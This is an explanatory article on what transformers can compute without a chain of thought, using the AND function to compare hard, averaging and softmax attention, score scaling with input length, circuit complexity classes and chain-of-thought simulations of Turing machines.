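# What transformers can compute without a chain of thought: the AND function and the limits of parallel computation

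## Transformers, circuits and Turing machines: the background

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and predicts the next one. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and essentially all large language models now use it. A transformer can answer a question with the first token it outputs, or it can write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before answering. Theoretical computer scientists have worked out a good deal about which problems transformers can solve without a chain of thought, mostly by comparing them with older mathematical models of computation.

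Two problems that take about the same time on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that does one thing at a time, can be very different for a transformer. A Turing machine needs about N steps to compute the AND of N bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, because the only 0 may be the last bit it reaches. It also needs about N steps for parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A transformer can compute AND in its fixed layers, without any chain of thought. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that one attention head (the part of a layer that gathers information from across the input) is enough. But they also proved that, for one idealised kind of transformer, the chain of thought for parity must grow in proportion to N.

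### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all layers of the network, ending in one output token. It starts by turning tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). The model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary and another for each position in the sequence. Each input token's vector is added to the vector for its position, and the sum enters the first layer. The position vector is there because attention takes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of the things averaged.

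Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position i the layer multiplies the current vector by three matrices of learned weights, which yields a query q<sub>i</sub>, a key k<sub>i</sub> and a value v<sub>i</sub>. Attention then gives position i the vector

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

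Here s<sub>ij</sub> is the attention score of position j as computed from position i. It is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. The exponentials make all the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to 1, which gives the attention weights α<sub>ij</sub> (m runs over the same positions as j). The result a<sub>i</sub> is the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues included the square root because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce large dot products and make the training signal too weak.

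The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. This suits a model that has to predict each token from the ones before it. The last position can draw on the whole input, and the model produces its answer there. An attention head is one unit with its own three matrices. Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original design) and combines their results.

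The second part of the layer, the feed-forward part, applies the same rule to each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, and then multiplies and adds once more. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into the weights by hand, shows how to build a feed-forward network that computes any given Boolean function of m bits exactly. The network has 2<sup>m</sup> hidden units, so it is practical for a handful of bits that are already at one position but far too large for an input of thousands.

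Both parts add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Real models also rescale their vectors (layer normalisation). Many theoretical papers leave this out for simplicity, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it can drastically change what a transformer computes, depending on how one models it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, it outputs the token with the highest score. For yes-or-no problems, theorists often have the model compute a single number instead and use its sign as the answer.

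A transformer's number of layers does not change with the input, and within a layer all positions can do their arithmetic at the same time. This parallelism was a main attraction of the design in 2017. Recurrent networks, the usual choice until then, process tokens one after another, so they need a number of sequential operations proportional to the number of tokens, N. An attention layer needs only a constant number. The drawback is that the number of attention scores grows as N², because without a mask every position scores every other. A causal mask removes only about half of these scores. An input ten times as long therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many scores, in the same number of layers.

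### Three kinds of attention, and how many bits

The formula above describes softmax attention, the kind that real models use. It gives every visible position some positive weight, however low the score, which makes exact proofs awkward. Theorists therefore often work with one of two idealisations. Under hard attention, a head reads only the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule such as "take the leftmost" breaks ties. Under averaging hard attention, the head averages equally over all positions that tie for the highest score. For example, if a head scores four positions 2, 5, 5 and 1, hard attention with the leftmost rule gives them weights of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Averaging hard attention gives 0, ½, ½ and 0, and softmax attention gives about 0.02, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.01.

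Different papers have used plain "hard attention" for both idealisations, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023). The first is now usually called unique hard attention (UHAT) and the second average hard attention (AHAT), which is also called "saturated" attention.

Amiri and colleagues defend hard attention as a model of real heads partly by citing studies of trained language models, in which many heads concentrate on a few positions. Softmax attention also approaches averaging hard attention as all scores are multiplied by a larger and larger constant c. The c needed depends on the input length N, and *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) shows that a c proportional to log N is enough when the best score leads the next by a sufficient gap. With a lead of 1, every other position gets at most e<sup>−c</sup>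 times the weight of the top one. For N = 1,000 and c = 14, all the others together get less than a thousandth of the weight. If c stays at 14 and the input grows to a million tokens, the others can get about 45 per cent. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) makes the general point that the approximation holds at a fixed length and breaks down on longer strings.

We also need an assumption about the number of bits in the model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume log precision, which means that every number in the model has at most a fixed multiple of log N bits, where N is the length of the input. That is enough to identify a position in the input. For example, 11 bits cover GPT-3's 2,048 positions, and 20 bits cover a million. But one vector can't hold the whole of a long input, because the input grows with N and the vector grows only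 with log N.

Unlimited precision and fixed precision both have worse drawbacks than log precision. With unlimited precision, a single number can encode any amount of information, and early proofs that transformers can compute whatever a computer can relied on this. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but on a long enough input an even weight of 1/N then rounds down to zero, and a head can no longer average over the whole input. Log precision therefore allows slightly more precision than real hardware when N is very large, which is the right direction to err in when proving that transformers *cannot* do something.

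### A chain of thought is many passes

A chain of thought uses the same network and only runs it more often. The model runs a pass on the input and outputs a token, appends this token to the sequence, runs another pass on the longer sequence, and continues until it reaches the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a repeated function. If f(x) is the token that one pass outputs on the sequence x, then

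$$f^{0}(x)=x,\qquad f^{k+1}(x)=f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big),$$

where the dot means that the new token goes on the end.

Each written token depends on the one before it, so writing T tokens takes T passes in sequence, before the pass that gives the answer. Software can save work by storing the keys and values of earlier positions, which the causal mask keeps from changing, but the passes must still run one after another. A model with six layers that writes 1,000 tokens has gone through 6,000 layers in sequence before it starts on its answer. If the user instead adds 1,000 tokens to the question, each layer has more positions and more scores to compute, but the pass is still six layers deep. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) base their account in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* on this difference. They argue that without a chain of thought, the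 model's depth limits how many computations can follow one another, and that T intermediate tokens raise the limit to T.

### Turing machines and Boolean circuits

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells, with a read-and-write head on each tape. In one step it reads the symbols under its heads, looks up those symbols and its current state in a fixed table, writes new symbols, moves each head by one cell and changes its state. Its sequential time is the largest number of steps it takes to halt on any input of length N. To compute AND, the machine moves right until it reads a 0 or reaches the end of the input, which takes at most about N steps. The class P contains the problems that some Turing machine solves in polynomial time, such as within N² or N³ steps.

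A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes an output bit from N input bits. The basic gates are AND, OR and NOT. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between an input and the output, which measures how long the computation takes if every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready. The fan-in of a gate is the number of wires that enter it, and limiting it can make a circuit larger and deeper. The AND of 1,024 bits takes one gate if fan-in is unlimited, but a tree of 1,023 gates with depth 10 if fan-in is limited to two.

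A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length N. If these circuits can be entirely unrelated, a family can "solve" even problems that no algorithm can, because the answers can be wired in. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a single program with limited resources, such as a Turing machine with working memory proportional to log N, can produce the circuit for any given N.

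Circuit families sort problems into classes, and three of these matter here, along with P:

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in | The AND of N bits |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half of N bits 1? |
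| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log N, with a fan-in of at most two | The net effect of N shuffles of five objects (a *word problem*) |
| P | Turing machines in polynomial time | Given the wiring of a circuit and its input bits, find its output |

The digit in a name is the power of log N that bounds the depth: power zero is a constant, power one is log N itself. In their uniform versions the classes are nested,

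$$\mathrm{AC}^0\subseteq\mathrm{TC}^0\subseteq\mathrm{NC}^1\subseteq\mathrm{P}.$$

The first inclusion holds because TC0 only adds a kind of gate. The second holds because we can replace each wide gate with a small network of two-input gates that has logarithmic depth, which is easy for AND and OR (the tree above) but harder for majority. The third holds because a Turing machine can construct the circuit and evaluate it gate by gate. The first is the only inclusion for which the larger class has been proved strictly larger.

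A transformer's forward pass resembles a circuit of constant depth. The layers set the depth, a head that attends to all positions at once works like a gate with unlimited fan-in, and a longer input adds gates but not levels. Kolaitis and Sengupta say this resemblance is why researchers now measure transformers mainly against circuits rather than the older classes of languages defined by grammars and automata, which suit networks that read one token at a time. Proofs based on it place a single pass in AC0 or TC0, depending on the type of attention and the numerical precision.

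### Expressible and learnable

A problem is *expressible* if some setting of the weights solves it. Papers differ over how much of the model may change with the input length. Yang and colleagues let the position vectors and the number of bits depend on N, and where a recipe needs weights that depend on a maximum length, they state how the number of weights grows. Amiri and colleagues allow a different transformer for each length, as long as the number of layers and heads stays bounded. Since they want to prove that short chains of thought are impossible, allowing more transformers makes their result stronger.

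Most of the impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit. In a 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a log-precision transformer cannot solve in general, but add that it may still solve them when N is small. Some of these results assume that certain complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe.

A problem is *learnable* if training actually finds weights that solve it. No training method can find weights that do not exist, so a proof of impossibility also covers trained models. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Parity is the standard example. A known setting of the weights computes it with softmax attention in a single pass, but Strobl and colleagues report that transformers in experiments failed to learn it for strings of 2 to 50 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers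 with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can recognise regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. It also notes that the theorem overestimates what transformers learn, because they are hard to train on such tasks.

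## How one attention head computes AND

An attention head can compute AND with only six weights. Suppose the model represents the token 0 by the vector (1, 0) and the token 1 by (0, 1), with no information about position, and suppose that queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query weights (1, 1) add the two entries, so every query is 1. The key weights (b, 0) give a key of b to each position that holds a 0 and a key of zero to each position that holds a 1. Because every query is 1, each position's attention score equals its key. The value weights (0, 1) make each value equal to the bit at that position, so the head outputs a weighted average of the bits.

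The number b is how much higher a 0 scores than a 1. The same head computes AND under hard attention, uniform averaging and softmax attention, but the size of b and the reliability of the answer differ greatly among the three.

### Hard attention: select a 0

Under hard attention any positive b works, so let b = 1. On the input 11101111 the eight scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The head at the last position reads position 4, which has the highest score, and copies its bit, so the output is 0, which is correct. On 11111111 all eight scores are equal, so the leftmost rule selects position 1 and the head copies a 1.

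The tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the output, because positions that tie for the highest score always hold the same bit. If the input has three 0s, the head outputs 0 whichever one it reads. Averaging hard attention gives the same output, because the average of several 0s is 0 and the average of N 1s is 1. In both cases the output is exactly 0 or 1 at every input length.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses AND, in the form of recognising strings made up only of 1s, as an example of a problem that hard attention can solve. A head attends to a 0 if the string contains one, and the model rejects the string if the head attended to a 0.

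Changing the key weights to (0, b) makes the head compute OR, because the 1s now get the higher score. On 00010000 the head attends to position 4 and copies a 1, and on 00000000 it can only copy a 0. The causal mask limits the head at each position to the bits up to and including that position, so a single pass with the AND weights computes the AND of every prefix of the input. On 11101111 the outputs at the eight positions are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

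An attention head that reads one position can compute a function of all N bits because, as Amiri and colleagues point out, the whole input determines *which* position the head reads. If we start from 11111111 and change any one bit to 0, the head moves to that bit. The head selects a position only if no other position has a higher score, so the selection depends on every bit even though the head copies just one. This method relies on a single 0 settling the answer, which no single bit does for parity.

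### Uniform averaging: measure the share of 1s

Now let b = 0. All scores are equal, so softmax attention gives every position a weight of 1/N, and the head outputs k/N, where k is the number of 1s. The output is 1 only if every bit is 1. On 11101111 it is 7/8. The *Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues lists this uniform average as a recipe for softmax attention and averaging hard attention, but not for unique hard attention, which can read only one position.

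The difficulty is in telling 1 from the next possible value, 1 − 1/N. A fixed cut-off fails sooner or later. With a cut-off of 0.99, for example, the model would wrongly accept a string of 1,000 bits that contains a single 0, because the average is 0.999. The cut-off has to move with N, and the head can supply what is needed if the input begins with a special marker token. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, use such a token when they build a transformer for parity: their averaging head outputs the token's share of the positions along with the share of 1s. For AND, let z be the number of 0s. With the marker there are N + 1 positions, so the 0s have a share of z/(N + 1) and the marker has a share of 1/(N + 1). The model computes half the marker's share minus the share of the 0s:

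$$s=\frac{\tfrac12-z}{N+1}.$$

This is positive if there are no 0s and negative otherwise, so its sign gives the right answer at every length. But s can be as small as 1/(2N + 2), which for a million bits is about 0.0000005.

Distinguishing 1 − 1/N from 1 requires about log<sub>2</sub> N binary places, which is 10 for a thousand bits and 20 for a million. Theorists usually assume this "log precision", but formats used in practice can be less precise. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits, so it rounds 1 − 1/N up to 1 once N reaches 512. Storing the share of 0s instead of the share of 1s avoids this rounding problem, because floating-point formats represent numbers near 0 more finely than numbers near 1.

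### Softmax attention: give the 0s an advantage

Softmax attention with a positive b lies between the other two constructions. A 0 has a score of b and contributes e<sup>b</sup> to the sum of exponentials, while each 1 contributes e<sup>0</sup> = 1. If there is one 0 among N bits, its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+N-1}.$$

The head outputs 1 − w on this input and 1 if all the bits are 1, so the model has to distinguish two outputs that differ by w. This gap is 1/N at b = 0, as with averaging, and approaches 1 as b grows, which matches hard attention.

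If b = 10, e<sup>b</sup> is about 22,000. On the input 11101111, the 0 then gets a weight of 0.9997, and the output is almost exactly 0. The weight on a single 0 falls as the input gets longer, because the small weights of all the 1s add up. It is about 0.96 with 1,000 bits, 0.69 with 10,000, 0.18 with 100,000, and 0.02 with a million.

Inputs with more 0s are easier because the weights on the 0s add up, so the hard cases for AND are strings that are nearly all 1s. In a string of a million bits, 46 zeros are enough to get more than half of the total weight. In a random string, about half the bits are 0, and these get 99.995 per cent of the weight at any length.

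To see how large b has to be, we can solve the formula for it:

$$b=\ln(N-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For the 0 to get half the weight, b must be about ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand bits and 13.8 for a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule for a single relevant token among N − 1 irrelevant ones. For the 0 to get 99 per cent of the weight, b must be 4.6 larger. Doubling the input adds only 0.7 to the required b, but no fixed b is enough for every length.

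*Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (2026) proves a more general version, in which one softmax head finds the smallest overlap between one vector of bits and all the vectors in a sequence. The overlap of two vectors is the number of places where both have a 1. If each vector is a single bit, the smallest overlap is the AND. The head's error is below ε on every sequence of up to n vectors if it multiplies its scores by at least ln(n/ε). For a million bits and an error of 0.01, this is 18.4, which matches the formula above.

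### Hahn's bound on the effect of one symbol

Adding heads and layers doesn't remove this fading. Hahn proved that in a softmax transformer with fixed weights, changing one input symbol other than the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most C/N, where C depends on the weights and the number of layers but not on N.

The proof bounds the effect of the change layer by layer. If all scores lie between −A and A, no position can get a weight above e<sup>2A</sup>/(N − 1). In the first layer, the vector at the changed position may change a lot, but every other position gives it a weight of order 1/N. In the next layer, an unchanged position again gives that vector a weight of order 1/N, and the other vectors it averages have changed only by order 1/N, so its total change is still of order 1/N. The feed-forward part can magnify differences only by a constant factor, and since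 the number of layers is fixed, all these factors multiply to a constant.

For AND, this means that as N grows, the outputs for a string of N 1s and for the same string with one 0 get closer together, even though the correct answers are opposite. In the single-head construction, the constant in the bound is roughly e<sup>b</sup>, or about 22,000 when b = 10. The bound therefore has no visible effect at N = 1,000 but a large one at N = 1,000,000.

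The bound limits how clearly the model can separate the two cases, but the model can still answer correctly. In the averaging construction, s has the right sign at every length. Chiang and Cholak made the same point with two other problems, parity and whether the first bit is 1. They wrote down weights for both, and the models were perfectly accurate on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the probability the models gave to the right answer drifted towards one half as the strings grew.

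A tiny margin is still a practical problem, because rounding can wipe it out and it makes layers hard to combine. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if one part of a model produces values only about 1/N apart, a later part that needs clean 0s and 1s can't use them. Every way around Hahn's bound drops at least one of its assumptions, which the paper lists as ordinary softmax attention, weights that do not depend on N, position vectors of bounded size, and position-wise operations that magnify small differences by at most a constant factor.

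### Scaling the scores with the length

The simplest repair follows from the formula for b. If the required advantage grows like ln N, the model can multiply all its scores by ln N before it takes the exponentials. Chiang and Cholak proposed this in 2022. A 0 with an advantage of b then has a weight of

$$w=\frac{N^{b}}{N^{b}+N-1}.$$

This stays just above one half at every length when b = 1, but when b = 2 it is at least 0.8 and approaches 1 as N grows. The table shows the gap between the head's output when all N bits are 1 and its output when one of them is 0.

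| N | Hard attention | Averaging (b = 0) | Softmax, b = 10 | Softmax, b = 2, scores multiplied by ln N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.917 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.181 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.999999 |

A small feed-forward network can then make the answer exact. Yang, Chiang and colleagues use one with two hidden units that maps values of ¼ or less to 0 and values of ¾ or more to 1. In the last column, strings containing a 0 never give an output above 0.2, so a length-scaled softmax head followed by this network computes AND exactly at every length, as hard attention does. Without length scaling and with b = 10, the same network gives exact answers only up to about 7,300 bits. But scaling isn't enough if the original advantage is too small. With b = ½, a lone 0 among a million bits gets a weight of only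 about 0.001, even with the ln N scaling.

Chiang and Cholak also tested the idea by training transformers to decide whether a string's first bit is 1. They trained ordinary transformers on strings of around 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000. The models trained on the shortest strings did hardly better than guessing. They think training makes the first position's advantage just large enough for the lengths it covers, so the other positions outweigh it on longer strings. With scores multiplied by ln N, the models reached perfect accuracy from every training length. The benefit was smaller in English-to-Vietnamese translation. Scaling raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) from 11.4 to 12.4 when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences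 had the same range of lengths.

Layer normalisation is another repair in theory. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries, then divides them by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. If ε is zero, a vector such as (s, −s) has the same size after normalisation however small s is, so a margin of order 1/N becomes a margin of constant size. But Chiang and Cholak note that every implementation they know of uses a positive ε, to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. With the value in their experiments, 0.00001, one normalisation can magnify a difference by at most a factor of 316, so Hahn's bound applies again with a larger constant.

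One of the other two repairs is to use position vectors that grow with N, which can make the scores grow as well. The other is rounding. Rounding is easy if a value only has to become 0 or 1 and is already close to one of them. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that if the model has to keep about log N bits of a number, a feed-forward network must get wider or deeper as N grows.

### Dispersion in trained models

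The fading of softmax weights on long inputs is also called dispersion, dilution or attention fading. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this must happen in every head of an ordinary softmax transformer whose inputs come from a finite set, because the scores then stay within fixed limits at every length. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no position in an input of length N can get a weight above e<sup>δ</sup>/N.

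They measured the spread, δ, in two of Google's open language models on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. At 4,000 tokens, a spread of 5.7 allows at most 7 per cent of the weight on any one token, so the average head could not have singled out one token in this text. A few heads had more than enough spread to do so, since 14.8 would allow half the weight on one token among more than two million. The same heads might reach larger spreads on other inputs.

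Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384. The task is related to OR and AND, which are the maximum and minimum of a set of bits, but it is harder because large sets contain many items almost as large as the largest. Sharpening the trained model's attention weights according to how spread out they were raised the last figure only to 14.0 per cent. Full hard attention would not be enough to fix such a model, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

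Work from 2026 tries to reduce dispersion in practice, often by scaling attention scores by log N. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, reviews a variant called Scalable-Softmax that multiplies the scores by s log N, with s learned separately by each head. It also cites a 2025 proof that scaling by log N is necessary to keep attention sharp. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document at a scale of a million tokens to dispersion. Its remedies include this scaling and a shortlist that removes most documents before the model computes its softmax. *DashAttention* (2026) selects parts of a long text by pooling the scores of several heads, and for this it uses entmax, a relative of softmax that can give weights of exactly zero.

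One scaling rule may not suit every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows that as the input gets longer, the number of positions a head effectively spreads its weight over grows differently for different tasks, so heads need different scaling factors. In the two softmax constructions for AND, for example, multiplying the scores by ln N fixes the head that looks for a 0 but doesn't change the averaging head, because its scores are all equal. If a trained averaging head's scores were only *roughly* equal, the scaling would make its attention less even, which might be harmful.

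### Simulating hard attention in general

AND is an unusually easy case for softmax attention. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues worked out how much a model must multiply its scores to imitate any transformer with averaging hard attention. What matters most is the gap γ between the highest score and the next one down. If the input vectors stay bounded, a factor of order

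$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{N}{\gamma}$$

is enough to bring the outputs as close as, say, 1/N or 1/N². In the AND head γ is the constant b, so the factor is of order log N, which is the length scaling from before. Heads that must tell neighbouring positions apart often have gaps that shrink like 1/N or faster, and the factor then grows at least as fast as N log N.

Imitating unique hard attention with softmax attention usually requires breaking ties, because softmax splits its weight evenly between tied positions. The model has to add a small bonus to each score that depends on position, such as j/(2N) for position j if the head should select the rightmost tied position. The bonuses of neighbouring positions differ by only 1/(2N), so the scores have to grow in proportion to N for the head to select one. AND needs no such bonus because the tied positions all hold the same bit.

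The 2024 result left a small error in the outputs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) removes it for models with log precision. The construction keeps all the weights of the hard-attention model and scales the scores enough that each layer's error is smaller than the last bit the model stores. Rounding then removes the error before the next layer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives conversions that also account for rounding in the attention weights.

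Rounding can make softmax attention with a fixed b behave exactly like hard attention. Software usually subtracts the highest score from all the scores before it takes exponentials, so a 0 contributes 1 to the sum and each 1 contributes e<sup>−b</sup>. In 32-bit arithmetic, e<sup>−b</sup> rounds to zero once b exceeds about 104. A single 0 then gets all the weight, however many 1s there are, and Hahn's bound no longer applies because the arithmetic is no longer smooth. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) relies on a finite-precision softmax that selects a position exactly, in a model that uses the same number of bits per number at every input length. An advantage of 104 is about three times the largest spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in the Gemma models.

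## Why Turing-machine time does not carry over to transformers

A Turing machine needs about N steps to compute the AND of N bits, whereas a transformer needs only one attention head and no chain of thought. This may seem to clash with a well-known theorem that links chains of thought to Turing machines. It is tempting to argue like this:

1. With a chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, at a cost of about one token per step.
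2. Therefore, if every Turing machine needs about t steps to solve a problem, a transformer needs about t tokens.

Researchers have proved statement 1, but statement 2 does not follow from it. The simulation shows that t tokens are enough, but the transformer may have a shorter method that doesn't imitate a Turing machine. Amiri and colleagues use AND to illustrate that Turing-machine time is an upper limit on how long a chain of thought has to be, but not a lower limit.

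Researchers use Turing-machine steps to estimate token counts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) does so for a simple idealised model, and predicts that the count grows in proportion to the length of the input or output for the tasks it covers. The simulation supports such an estimate as a sufficient number of tokens, but a transformer can need far fewer.

### How a chain of thought simulates a Turing machine

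A Turing machine's tape can be very long, so no single vector in the model can hold it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction records the changes to the tape instead. Each token stands for one step and contains the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To produce the next token, the model must work out which symbol is now under the head. As Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, the model adds up the past moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote then.

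For example, suppose the head starts at cell 0. The machine writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there when the machine wrote *b*, so it now reads *b*.

In the transformer, one attention head does the adding. It attends evenly to all earlier positions, with a value of 1 for a move to the right, −1 for a move to the left and 0 for an input token. Averaging over i positions gives h/i, where h is the number of the current cell. The model then has to compare h with the cell numbers from earlier steps, but each of those comes divided by a different i. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the denominators with layer normalisation. The model forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1, and the result depends only on h. The dot product of the vectors for cells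 g and h is

$$\frac{gh+1}{\sqrt{(g^2+1)(h^2+1)}},$$

which is 1 if g = h and smaller otherwise. A head with hard attention can therefore find earlier visits to the same cell, and a tiny bonus for later positions makes it pick the most recent one. If there was no earlier visit, the cell still holds an input symbol or a blank. A feed-forward network then looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table, which is finite, and this determines the next token.

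A Turing-machine run of t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each output symbol. The proof assumes averaging hard attention, log precision, a mask that hides each position from itself, and layer normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the vector. Amiri and colleagues give a variant for unique hard attention that writes the cell number into each token, so the model doesn't have to add up the moves. This variant requires the vocabulary and the model's width to grow with the input.

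### More realistic versions of the simulation

Comparing cell numbers requires high precision. The dot product is 0.99 for cells 2 and 3, but for cells 99 and 100 it is only about 0.000000005 less than 1. Softmax attention would need very large scaling factors to distinguish cells with gaps this small.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by writing positions in binary, so that different cells have clearly different scores. Their softmax transformer still needs only about t tokens, but its depth and width must grow in proportion to log t. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens. They also trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles, and models with an ordinary chain of thought failed beyond a certain context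 length. Making the models larger helped, as their theorem suggests, but going from 16 to 32 bits of precision made almost no difference.

An ordinary chain of thought also keeps a record of every step, even if the machine uses little memory. In a second construction from the same paper, the model periodically stops, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The context then grows with s, the number of tape cells the machine uses, instead of t. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, achieve a context of s + 1 tokens with a model whose size and precision don't depend on input length. Their earlier construction of this kind took about s tokens per machine step. The new one takes about s<sup>c</sup>, where c can be as small as we like if the model has enough heads and layers. For a two-tape machine and a model in which heads times layers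 is 6,000, s<sup>c</sup> is at most 2 for up to 2<sup>500</sup> cells of memory.

The number of tokens needed per machine step varies between constructions. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses four tokens per step of a one-tape machine. The 2024 construction by Li, Liu and colleagues needs about t log t tokens for t steps because it first turns the machine into a circuit. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction that uses softmax attention with the same weights at every length, by Jiang and colleagues in 2026, and it needs exponentially many tokens. Most of the other models need about one token per step, up to a small factor.

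### Why a Turing machine needs N steps for AND

For AND to be a counterexample, we also have to know that no Turing machine can compute it much faster than by scanning the input. A machine that computes AND correctly must answer 1 when the input is N ones. If it halted without reading some cell, it would make the same moves and still answer 1 if that cell held a 0, which would be wrong. The machine must therefore read all N cells on this input, which takes at least N steps because its head reads one cell per step.

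The proof doesn't depend on the tape. A machine that could jump to any cell in one step would still need N steps in the worst case if it read one bit at a time. The average can be much lower. On random bits, a machine that stops at the first 0 reads fewer than two bits on average.

A transformer could imitate the scan by generating roughly N tokens. In each pass, the attention heads would score every position just to fetch the next bit. The head that computes AND directly gets the answer by scoring every position once. The simulation is wasteful here because each pass can compare thousands of positions at once but does the work of only one Turing-machine step.

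### Sequential time, work and depth

A Turing machine's running time combines two quantities that are separate in a circuit, its size and its depth. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, call them work and depth and use them for parallel algorithms in general. A machine that performs one operation at a time has a running time equal to its work, even if the depth is small.

The usual way to add n numbers is to keep a running total, which has a depth of about n. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes about the same work, but the depth is only log<sub>2</sub> n, rounded up. A tree of two-input gates computes AND in the same way. For 1,024 bits, it has 10 rounds, which use 512, 256, 128 gates and so on, down to 1. With only 100 processors, the larger rounds would take more than one step each, and the computation would take 18 steps.

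| How to compute the AND of 1,024 bits | Work | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | About 1,024 steps | About 1,024 steps |
| Tree of two-input AND gates | 1,023 gates | 10 gates |
| One AND gate with unlimited fan-in | 1 gate with 1,024 input wires | 1 gate |
| One attention head, at the last position | 1,024 scores and one weighted average | 1 layer, with no chain of thought |

The last two rows count as one operation something that hardware builds from smaller ones. A chip computing a softmax has to add 1,024 exponentials, which takes 10 rounds if it adds them in pairs. The attention head's actual running time is therefore closer to that of the tree of gates than to that of the single wide gate. With enough processors, increasing the input length N from a thousand bits to a million only raises the number of rounds from 10 to 20.

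The length of a chain of thought depends mainly on the computation's depth, because each token can only be generated after the one before it. AND takes a Turing machine N steps only because its total work is about N. Its depth is tiny, so a transformer doesn't need a chain of thought to compute it.

### Parallel machines that write to the same cell

Computer scientists found a similar gap in an older model, the parallel random-access machine, in which many processors run in lockstep and share one memory. In one step, each processor can read or write any cell. As Blelloch and Maggs explain, versions of the model differ in whether several processors may write to the same cell at once.

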